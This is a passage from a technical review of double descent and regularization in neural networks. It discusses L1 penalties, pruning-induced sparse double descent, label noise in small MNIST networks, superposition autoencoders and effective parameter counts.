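where σ² is the noise variance, θ is a randomly chosen true weight, Z is standard normal noise and η(x; κ) is the soft-thresholding rule with threshold κ. In effect, the model sees each true weight through noise of size τ and soft-thresholds it, and the second equation sets κ so that exactly P of the N weights survive. The noise level in the first equation is the test loss itself, so errors in some weights make the others harder to estimate.

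The table gives solutions of these equations for a noise variance of 1, an SNR of 2 and 1% of the true weights nonzero. Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 2.

| Weights per example (N/P) | Excess error, smallest L1 norm | Excess error, smallest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

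The L1 error falls from the peak, rises well above the error of a model that has learned nothing, and then falls slowly back towards that level. Li and Wei proved that the error always falls just past the threshold and again at very large sizes, and that it rises somewhere in between if the share of nonzero true weights is small enough. In the table, the error rises because the number of nonzero true weights grows with the model, and at 100 weights per example it equals the number of examples.

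Ju, Lin and Liu (2020), in *Overfitting Can Be Harmless for Basis Pursuit, But Only to a Degree*, kept the number s of nonzero true weights fixed and proved a bound for finite models. With high probability, the distance between the fitted and true weights, divided by the size of the noise, is at most

2 + 8 (7P / ln N)^(1/4).

The bound falls as N grows and does not depend on the strength of the signal. In simulations with 500 examples, signal strength barely affected the L1 error while that error was falling, but it greatly affected the L2 error. The bound is almost useless as a guarantee because its conditions require more than 100,000 examples and 10²⁴ weights even when s = 1, though Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the constants may be loose. They also proved a lower bound that shrinks as 1/√(ln N), so the error can fall only very slowly. Halving that lower bound requires going from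 a thousand weights to a trillion. At extreme sizes the error rises again because some irrelevant inputs happen to look almost the same as relevant ones in the training data, and the fit uses them instead.

The results above are for a vanishing penalty. Mitra states that a finite penalty suppresses the peak, but plots this only for L2. Li and Wei restate the equations for the lasso, which is linear regression with a positive L1 penalty, and these confirm that a finite L1 penalty also suppresses the peak. At N = P, with the same noise and sparsity as in the table, the equations give an excess error of 2.6 for λ = 0.06, 0.20 for λ = 0.74, 0.07 for λ near 2, and 0.20 again for λ = 4.3. The best L2 penalty gives 1.0. L1 has this advantage because the true weights are very sparse. For normally distributed true weights, as in Advani and Saxe's linear network, no method has a lower expected test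 loss than tuned L2.

### Pruning back into the peak

Pruning, which deletes weights, can also make a network sparse. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained large networks on images with 20%, 40% or 80% wrong labels. Their networks included the fully connected LeNet-300-100 on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then pruned the networks in rounds of 20% until almost no weights were left, a procedure that Quétu and Tartaglione later followed. He, Xie and colleagues divide their results into four phases.

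| Phase | What happens as more weights go |
|---|---|
| Light | training and test accuracy stay close to those of the full network |
| Critical | training accuracy is about to drop; test accuracy falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | test accuracy climbs, often well above that of the full network |
| Collapsed | training and test accuracy both drop sharply |

This is model-wise double descent in reverse. The full network is past the interpolation threshold, and pruning shrinks it to the point where it can only just memorize the wrong labels. With still fewer weights, it can't memorize them all. With more label noise, the critical phase began after fewer deletions, since memorizing more wrong labels takes more weights. The sweet phase moved to higher sparsity and generally began only after more than 90% of the weights were gone, which takes about eleven rounds of pruning.

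The dip appeared when He and colleagues removed the smallest weights, when they selected weights with a gradient-based score, and even when they chose weights at random. It also appeared with four ways of retraining. They did not see it in ResNet-18 with clean labels, and suggest that it may be too narrow there to stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

Most of the dip comes from overtraining. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, He and colleagues also plotted the best test accuracy at any epoch. This best accuracy generally rose with pruning until early in the sweet phase, dropping only slightly in the critical phase. Moderate sparsity therefore lowered the final test accuracy but hardly changed the best accuracy reached during training.

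He et al. propose that the dip in test accuracy reflects how far the weights move from their initial values. In LeNet-300-100, this distance was greatest at about the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest. The match was weaker in ResNet-18, perhaps because doubling the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and halving those in the next changes the distance but not the output. They also restored the deleted weights at zero and continued training at a low learning rate. The networks soon overfitted badly again, so high sparsity helped only while the weights stayed removed.

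### Avoiding the dip

Quétu and Tartaglione (2023), in *DSD²*, found that the dip appears only when the starting network is large enough. On CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels, shallow or narrow convolutional networks showed only the sweet and collapsed phases, with no peak, and the dip emerged as the networks were made deeper or wider. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best network had lost 87% of its weights when up to 12.5% of the labels were wrong, and about 99.8% when 15% or more were wrong, leaving roughly 20,000 of 11 million weights.

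Their remedy is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns partly from the outputs of a trained "teacher". They minimized

0.2 × (loss against the labels) + 0.8 × (mismatch with the teacher's predicted probabilities).

The student was a convolutional network with 4.9 million weights, and the teacher was a ResNet-18, either complete or already pruned to its best size. The table gives the student's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, in brackets, the total number of operations used to train both networks, in units of 10¹⁵.

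| Wrong labels | No teacher | Complete teacher | Pruned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.0% (49) | 81.4% (50) | 81.3% (59) |
| 20% | 74.5% (49) | 81.5% (37) | 86.9% (83) |
| 50% | 64.4% (49) | 71.7% (50) | 75.9% (101) |

Distillation improved accuracy in every case. Quétu and Milovanović report that it also saves about a quarter of the computation, but this holds only at 20% noise with an unpruned teacher. Pruning the teacher first takes more computation than it saves. It is also unclear why the method works. A pruned teacher that never memorized the wrong labels can correct them for the student, but the dip also disappeared with an unpruned teacher, which has presumably memorized many of them.

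### L1 penalties in trained networks

The pruning results do not show what an L1 penalty would do, because the penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. Zhang (2024), in *Manipulating Sparse Double Descent*, tested L1 directly on networks with one hidden ReLU layer of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 units, trained on MNIST with SGD. Zhang treats the hidden layer as a learned representation and the output layer as a linear classifier on it, so the width is the size of the representation. At each width, Zhang trained separate networks with a range of L1 strengths.

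Zhang reports a version of sparse double descent at every width, with more rises and falls in the narrower networks. Because the lowest points stayed in the same place regardless of penalty strength, Zhang suggests that sparse double descent does not depend on width. That inference is weak because the observation concerns penalty strength rather than width.

The rest of the evidence is thin too. Zhang gives one small plot for each width and a short commentary that omits the penalty strengths, training length and number of runs. Networks with five or ten hidden units can reach very different solutions from different starting weights, so some of the extra bumps may be noise. The commentary also does not mention wrong labels. If the labels were clean, a clear dip would be surprising given He and colleagues' results.

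It is also unclear where these networks sit relative to the interpolation threshold. The widest has 79,510 parameters. If Zhang used all 60,000 training images with squared loss, the counting rule would put the threshold at about 755 hidden units, far above every width tested. A classification loss could put it much lower, as in the hinge-loss experiments. The paper gives reason to expect that test loss need not change smoothly as an L1 penalty grows, but it cannot show how large the effect is or when a penalty would remove it.

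Quétu and Tartaglione tried L1 once, on a ResNet-18 pruned in rounds on CIFAR-100 with 50% wrong labels. A strength of 0.00001 did not remove the dip, and at 0.0001 training failed. They report no results between those two values, so a strength in that range might work. Dropout before the last layer and stronger data augmentation did not remove the dip either.

The same paper tests "structured ℓ1-pruning", which uses no L1 penalty but ranks whole convolutional filters by the sum of their absolute weights and deletes the lowest. As the number of filters fell from 512 to 32, test accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.4% and then fell to 65.2%. A single rise and fall in accuracy is the ordinary U-shaped curve of test error, though Quétu and Tartaglione take it as a sign of the same behaviour.

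### L1 and the onset epoch

None of these works measures whether an L1 penalty delays the onset of overtraining. The linear results describe only the final fit. Zhang's results compare trained networks with one another, and He and colleagues compare best and final accuracy under pruning.

The closest evidence comes from *The Shapes of Regularization*. In its network with seven layers of weights and 256 units per hidden layer, accuracy on held-out digits rose, fell and then rose to a new high during training. The same happened with the L1 penalty, so L1 at that strength did not remove the temporary drop. The tutorial does not report the epoch at which accuracy began to fall with or without the penalty, and it tracks accuracy, which can change direction at a different epoch from test loss. Final accuracy was 93.7% with L1, 94.9% with L2 and 93.3% with neither, differences about as large as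 the variation between runs.

The L2 onset formula from Advani and Saxe's equations does not carry over to L1. It depends on rotating the axes so that each direction learns independently. This rotation preserves the sum of squared weights, which L2 penalizes, but not the sum of absolute weights, which L1 penalizes. For example, rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), whose squares still add up to 1 but whose absolute values add up to 1.41. The directions therefore remain coupled under an L1 penalty, and the onset time for one depends on the others.

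## Small networks in which the peak is weak or missing

Some small fully connected networks have no peak even without a penalty, so there is nothing for a penalty to remove. Almeida's MNIST networks, which started from random weights, had no peak, and several later experiments gave the same result or a stranger one. Comparing their set-ups with those of small networks that do have a peak gives a fair idea of what a peak depends on.

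### Clean and noisy digits

Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, returned to the task behind Belkin and colleagues' MNIST curve, with 4,000 training images and one hidden layer of 1 to 1,000 units. They trained on cross-entropy with plain SGD for 4,000 epochs, about 125,000 steps, and lowered the learning rate from 0.05 to about 0.006 along the way. They used no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. In separate runs they kept the original labels or gave 10% or 20% of the images a random label, drawn once before training. (A random label is right one time in ten, so 10% noise here means about 9% wrong labels.)

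With the original labels, test error fell steadily as the network widened. Training error reached about zero at 15 hidden units, and the test curve changed slope there but did not rise. Gu and colleagues suggest that even this bend may come from the few wrong labels already in MNIST. With 10% or 20% random labels, test error fell, climbed to a peak near the threshold and fell again, and more noise made the peak higher. The runs differed only in label noise, so the noise determined whether these networks showed a visible peak.

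A network with 15 units has 11,935 parameters, less than a third of the 40,000 that the counting rule predicts for squared loss. The number is lower because zero classification error is easier to reach than zero squared loss.

In a thesis covering the same networks, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent*, Gu (2024) concludes that the peak is not universal and depends on how hard the task is for the network. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 for only 200 epochs had a peak without any added noise. Gu and colleagues think this may be because CIFAR-10 contains more wrong labels than MNIST. But according to Rylan Schaeffer, who worked on *Double Descent Demystified*, a peak requires only that the best possible model of the given type makes some errors. Clean MNIST digits barely meet that condition, since a modest network can classify nearly all of them correctly.

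Gu and colleagues also investigated why test error falls again in wide networks. For each mislabelled training image, they found the correctly labelled images with the most similar hidden-layer output and checked whether most of them belonged to the image's true class. Most did for roughly 70% of mislabelled images before the threshold and for nearly all of them in the widest digit networks, while test accuracy rose to 85%. A wide network places a "4" labelled "9" among the other 4s and fits the wrong label as an exception, so it still classifies new 4s nearby correctly. This explanation does not hold for ResNet18, where the share of such images fell to zero at the threshold and stayed there, but test error still came down again.

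### A threshold at ten hidden units or fewer

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos tried to reproduce double descent in an appendix to *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, published in January 2026. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 10,000 units on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or all 60,000 MNIST training images, using full-batch AdamW and no explicit regularization. At most ten hidden units were enough to fit each training set. Beyond that width, test error fell steadily as the networks got wider, and it fell faster with more training images.

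They describe this as part of the double descent curve, but several features of the experiment make the rest of the curve hard to see. There is almost no room for a first descent and a rise between 2 and 10 units. The labels were clean. Each run ended at convergence or once training error reached zero, which works much like early stopping. In Advani and Saxe's networks, by contrast, most of the damage came late in very long runs.

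The two MNIST thresholds are hard to reconcile. Gu and colleagues needed 15 units for 4,000 images, while Karakasis and Sidiropoulos needed at most 10 for fifteen times as many. A network with 10 units has 7,960 parameters, or about 7.5 images per parameter, which is close to the ratio that Spigler and colleagues measured in deep networks with the hinge loss. The thresholds probably differ because of the training procedures. One study ran AdamW until the network fitted the data, and the other ran SGD for a fixed time with a decreasing learning rate. Effective model complexity takes the training procedure into account, as well as the network's size, for this reason.

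Another reason for doubt is that PyTorch's AdamW optimizer applies a weight decay of 0.01 by default, so an experimenter who adds no penalty can still be training with one.

### Wide networks that fit the data and predict badly

Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. Test loss fell for a second time between about 50 and 1,000 hidden units, then rose again in wider networks. To find out why, they retrained a network with 5,000 hidden units under four settings. Training loss was zero to three decimal places under all four.

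| Learning rate | Epochs | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 0.523 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | 0.048 |

Kim and colleagues suspect insufficient training. They cite theory showing that gradient descent approaches its final solution very slowly, at a rate logarithmic in time, even after the loss is tiny. The table does not fit that explanation well. If the steps are small, the result depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs. This product is 40 in both the second and fourth rows, yet the test losses differ by a factor of more than ten. The larger steps seem to have acted as a regularizer by leading to a different solution. With the higher learning rate, the late rise disappeared and the usual double descent curve returned.

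They also froze the hidden weights at random values and trained only the output layer of networks with 4,000 to 8,000 units. These networks reached zero training error but had very large test errors. They conclude that a network needs to learn good features to predict well. However, Belkin and colleagues' random-feature models never learned features, yet predicted well far past the threshold.

Another possible explanation is the size of the starting weights. Kim and colleagues drew the hidden weights with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the output weights with one of 0.1. By a rough calculation, a network with 5,000 units then starts with outputs of a typical size between 6 and 23, depending on the activation function, while the correct values are of order 1. With only 4,000 images, part of these weights lies in the frozen subspace and never decays, which raises the test error however good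 the features are.

A simulation in the same paper shows how much the choice of network sizes matters. Kim and colleagues trained six networks on 500 examples generated by a small tanh network with two hidden layers of five units. Test error was 0.05 for the smallest network, which had 141 parameters, 0.16 for one with 661 parameters and 0.21 for one with about a million. Error could have risen steadily with size, or it could have peaked and then partly descended, because the threshold should be somewhere near 500 parameters and they tried no sizes between 661 and a million. With 50,000 examples, all six networks had an error of 0.01.

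### Autoencoders that store examples or features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, found a clear peak in networks with only two hidden units. Their networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after squeezing it through a small hidden layer. Each input had 10,000 numbers, or "features". Each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so an input had about ten nonzero features. They scaled every input to length 1. The network computes

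h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

with the same weights W in both steps, and the loss is the squared difference between x′ and x. They took 50,000 full-batch steps with AdamW and varied the number of training examples, T, while keeping the network the same size.

With two hidden units, h is a point in a plane and can be plotted. When T is small, the network in effect stores the training examples. It maps them to the corners of a regular polygon with T sides. The bias and the ReLU remove the contribution of every corner except the correct one, so the network reproduces each training input from its position. The columns of W, one for each feature, are scattered with no clear pattern.

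When T is large, from about 5,000 in these runs, five of the features form a regular pentagon, and the network practically ignores the other 9,995. The stored features are also useful for new inputs. In both regimes the network packs more items into the plane than the plane has dimensions, which is the "superposition" of the title. Between the two regimes the weights show neither pattern, and the test loss, averaged over four random datasets for each T, rises to a peak. Henighan and colleagues found similar regions of rising test loss when they varied both T and the number of hidden units.

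There is no label noise here, because the target is the input itself. But two hidden units cannot encode 10,000 features, so even the best network makes errors, as Schaeffer's condition requires. The network has 30,000 weights and biases and must produce 10,000 numbers per example, so the counting rule puts the threshold at three examples, when it is actually in the hundreds or thousands. The rule fails because nearly all of those numbers should be zero, and the ReLU outputs exactly zero for any negative sum. Most of the requirements are therefore inequalities, as with the hinge loss, and use up few degrees of freedom.

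A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1 on an input of length 1. The loss in the original runs peaked at about 1.01, only about 1% worse. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment from its description, saw test losses as high as 5,000. Jermyn's networks also needed 20,000 examples before they stored features. Nobody has identified the cause of these differences, so the existence of the peak is much better established than its height. Jermyn confirmed that the weights grow as T increases and shrink rapidly once the network stores features, which fits Belkin and colleagues' small-norm account.

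Training used a weight decay of 0.01 by default. In networks with four hidden units, Henighan and colleagues found that less weight decay made the peak higher and that a weight decay of 1.0 removed it. Training for more epochs at 0.01 also made the peak higher. The learning rates over all 50,000 steps add up to about 25, so at a weight decay of 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient from the data shrinks by 22%, to e^(−0.25) of its initial size. At 1.0 it shrinks to e^(−25) of its initial size, which is almost nothing. The default penalty was therefore very weak, which makes the peak less surprising. Henighan and colleagues do not report how the lowest test loss compares at the two settings, so the stronger penalty may raise it.

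Jermyn also found that weight decay did not change the number of examples at which the network begins to store features. That transition depended on how often each feature occurred, and came after roughly ten occurrences. With two hidden units and 10,000 examples, some networks learned features early in training and lost them by the end. This is an unusually direct view of overtraining in the weights.

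### Hobbhahn's follow-up

Hobbhahn (2023), in *More findings on memorization and double descent*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 features, each zero with probability 0.99, and reports the same peak at datasets ten times smaller. The peak also appeared in a network with two separate weight matrices and a ReLU between them, and in a network without a ReLU trained with cross-entropy loss to identify the largest feature in its input. Hobbhahn concludes that the peak is regular and predictable. Henighan and colleagues are more cautious about their own runs, which needed careful tuning, a decaying learning rate and full-batch steps.

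None of Hobbhahn's experiments tests whether regularization removes the peak. In the first post, Hobbhahn notes only that a weight decay of 1 stops the weights from growing without limit under cross-entropy and makes them easier to interpret. In a second post, *More findings on maximal data dimension*, Hobbhahn trained MNIST classifiers with different weight decays and measured how far each training image had its own direction in the hidden layer, a possible sign of memorization. Hobbhahn expected weight decay to lower this measure, but it made little difference. The measure was also nearly the same for random starting weights as for a fully trained network, so it may not detect memorization at all.

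### Conditions for a visible peak

| Condition | Peak likely | Peak weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10% or 20% random labels, or a target no network of that type can fit | clean digits |
| Loss | squared loss, with test loss on the plot | cross-entropy, with only classification error on the plot |
| Optimizer | small starting weights, no hidden weight decay | strong weight decay, including an optimizer's default |
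| Epochs | training continues long after the data fit | training stops at zero training error |
| Sizes tried | many sizes close to the threshold | sizes a factor of ten apart |
| Outputs | several outputs, which put the threshold at tens of units | one output, with a threshold of a few units |

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Gu and colleagues varied only the noise, and Henighan and colleagues did the same with weight decay and the number of epochs. No comparable test on small networks isolates the loss or the spacing of sizes, so the evidence for those two conditions comes from comparisons between studies and the arithmetic of the threshold.

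By the same arithmetic, using one output instead of ten lowers the squared-loss threshold for 4,000 MNIST images from about 50 hidden units to about five. An experimenter who tries widths of 2, 10 and 100 would then miss the peak. Under cross-entropy, adding outputs does not raise the threshold by the same factor, as the 15-unit threshold shows.

The optimizer's effect is the hardest to predict. Plain SGD produced a peak on noisy digits but none on clean ones, and Kim and colleagues' results show that the learning rate alone can create or remove a late rise in test loss. A rise at 5,000 units, a hundred times the threshold, is not the double descent peak, but readers could easily mistake it for one if a plot covered only part of the range.

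### Effective parameters

These curves may be inconsistent because they are plotted against parameter count. Two networks with the same number of parameters can learn very different functions, depending on the optimizer, the regularization penalty and the length of training. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) instead measures how strongly a trained network's predictions depend on individual training labels.

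Suppose that a model's prediction for an input x is a weighted sum of the P training labels, Σ sᵢ(x)yᵢ. For a set of inputs, the number of effective parameters is

p = P × (average over the inputs of Σ sᵢ(x)²).

A model that always predicts the mean label has sᵢ = 1/P for every label, which gives p = 1. A model that copies the label of one training example has p = P. We can compute p on the training examples or on new inputs, and the two values can be very different.

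In Advani and Saxe's linear network, the part of the test error that comes from noise is σ_ε² times the average of Σ sᵢ(x)², so the earlier formulas for the final error also give the effective parameters. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples and no penalty.

| Weights | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 333 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
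| 909 | 909 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 1,111 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 111 |

On the training inputs, the count rises to 1,000 and stays there, because the model reproduces every label. On new inputs, it peaks at the threshold and then falls, so by this measure a model with 10,000 weights is simpler than one with 250. In this model, the count is low partly because the network barely responds to new inputs. A penalty also lowers the count on new inputs. At 1,000 weights and an SNR of 5, the best L2 penalty reduces it from infinity to about 700.

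A trained neural network's prediction can be approximated as a weighted sum of the training labels. With squared loss and one output, each small SGD step changes the prediction by an amount approximately proportional to the labels minus the current predictions. Adding up all the steps gives the approximate weights sᵢ(x). Jeffares and colleagues checked this approximation on a three-layer ReLU network of width 200, trained to tell threes from fives on 1,000 MNIST images. At small learning rates the error was negligible, and orders of magnitude smaller than the error of a single linear approximation around the initial parameters.

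They then trained Belkin and colleagues' cat-and-dog networks at increasing widths and found double descent in test loss. The curve's unexpected shape coincided with a divergence between the effective parameters on training inputs and on test inputs.

The effective parameter count p is more useful for diagnosing a peak in test error than as the horizontal axis of a plot. In the linear model, the noise part of the test error is exactly σ_ε² p/P, with p measured on new inputs. Plotting test error against p therefore removes much of the peak by construction, because p already includes the variance that causes it. An experimenter also can't know p before training, and computing it requires the gradient of the output for every training and test example at every step. The ordinary parameter count is less predictive, but an experimenter can choose it in advance.

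### Whether double descent matters in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, class double descent as an edge case with little direct bearing on real applications. They argue that practitioners regularize, both explicitly and through early stopping and SGD, and that the peak should not appear under appropriate regularization. They suggest this is one reason studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no peak. They value the research that double descent has prompted, including Heckel and Yilmaz's separate learning rates for different layers, but object to explanations that apply only to double descent.

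Regularization suppresses the peak when the penalty is well tuned, but ordinary settings often are not. Quétu and Tartaglione's ResNet-18 still showed a dip in accuracy under an L2 penalty of 0.0001, and some of Nakkiran and colleagues' convolutional networks, trained on clean labels, still showed a peak under early stopping. Language models may lack a peak simply because they are usually trained with few passes over very large datasets, and overtraining depends on reusing examples.

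Andrew Gordon Wilson's 2025 paper *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* agrees that double descent needs no special theory, arguing that it also appears in other kinds of model and that long-standing theories of generalization can account for it. But Wilson sees the second descent as an example of a general principle rather than a curiosity. He argues that a good model can represent a great many functions and has a mild bias toward simple ones that fit the data, and that this explains why large models work.

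The November 2026 paper *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* gives evidence for both sides. Its averaged predictions had no peak at the same number of parameters, which supports the complaint about parameter counts. But its single networks did have the peak, and people usually train and use a single network.

Even if the peak rarely matters, overtraining can still increase error far from it. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos also trained one-hidden-layer networks on small regression datasets, with and without a regularizer. They recorded the error of the network with the best validation result and the error after overfitting. The errors below are relative squared errors on "Diabetes", which has 10 inputs, and "Physico", which has 9.

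| Dataset | Hidden units | Best, no regularizer | After overfitting, no regularizer | After overfitting, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.274 | 0.292 |
| Diabetes | 20,000 | 0.104 | 0.225 | 0.223 |
| Physico | 1,000 | 0.265 | 0.613 | 0.649 |
| Physico | 20,000 | 0.266 | 0.533 | 0.536 |

Overfitting at least doubled the error in every row. The increase was somewhat smaller in networks twenty times as wide, as expected from the second descent, but their errors were still about twice the best ones. The regularizer changed the error by no more than the spread between runs, while choosing the network by its validation error avoided the increase at both widths.
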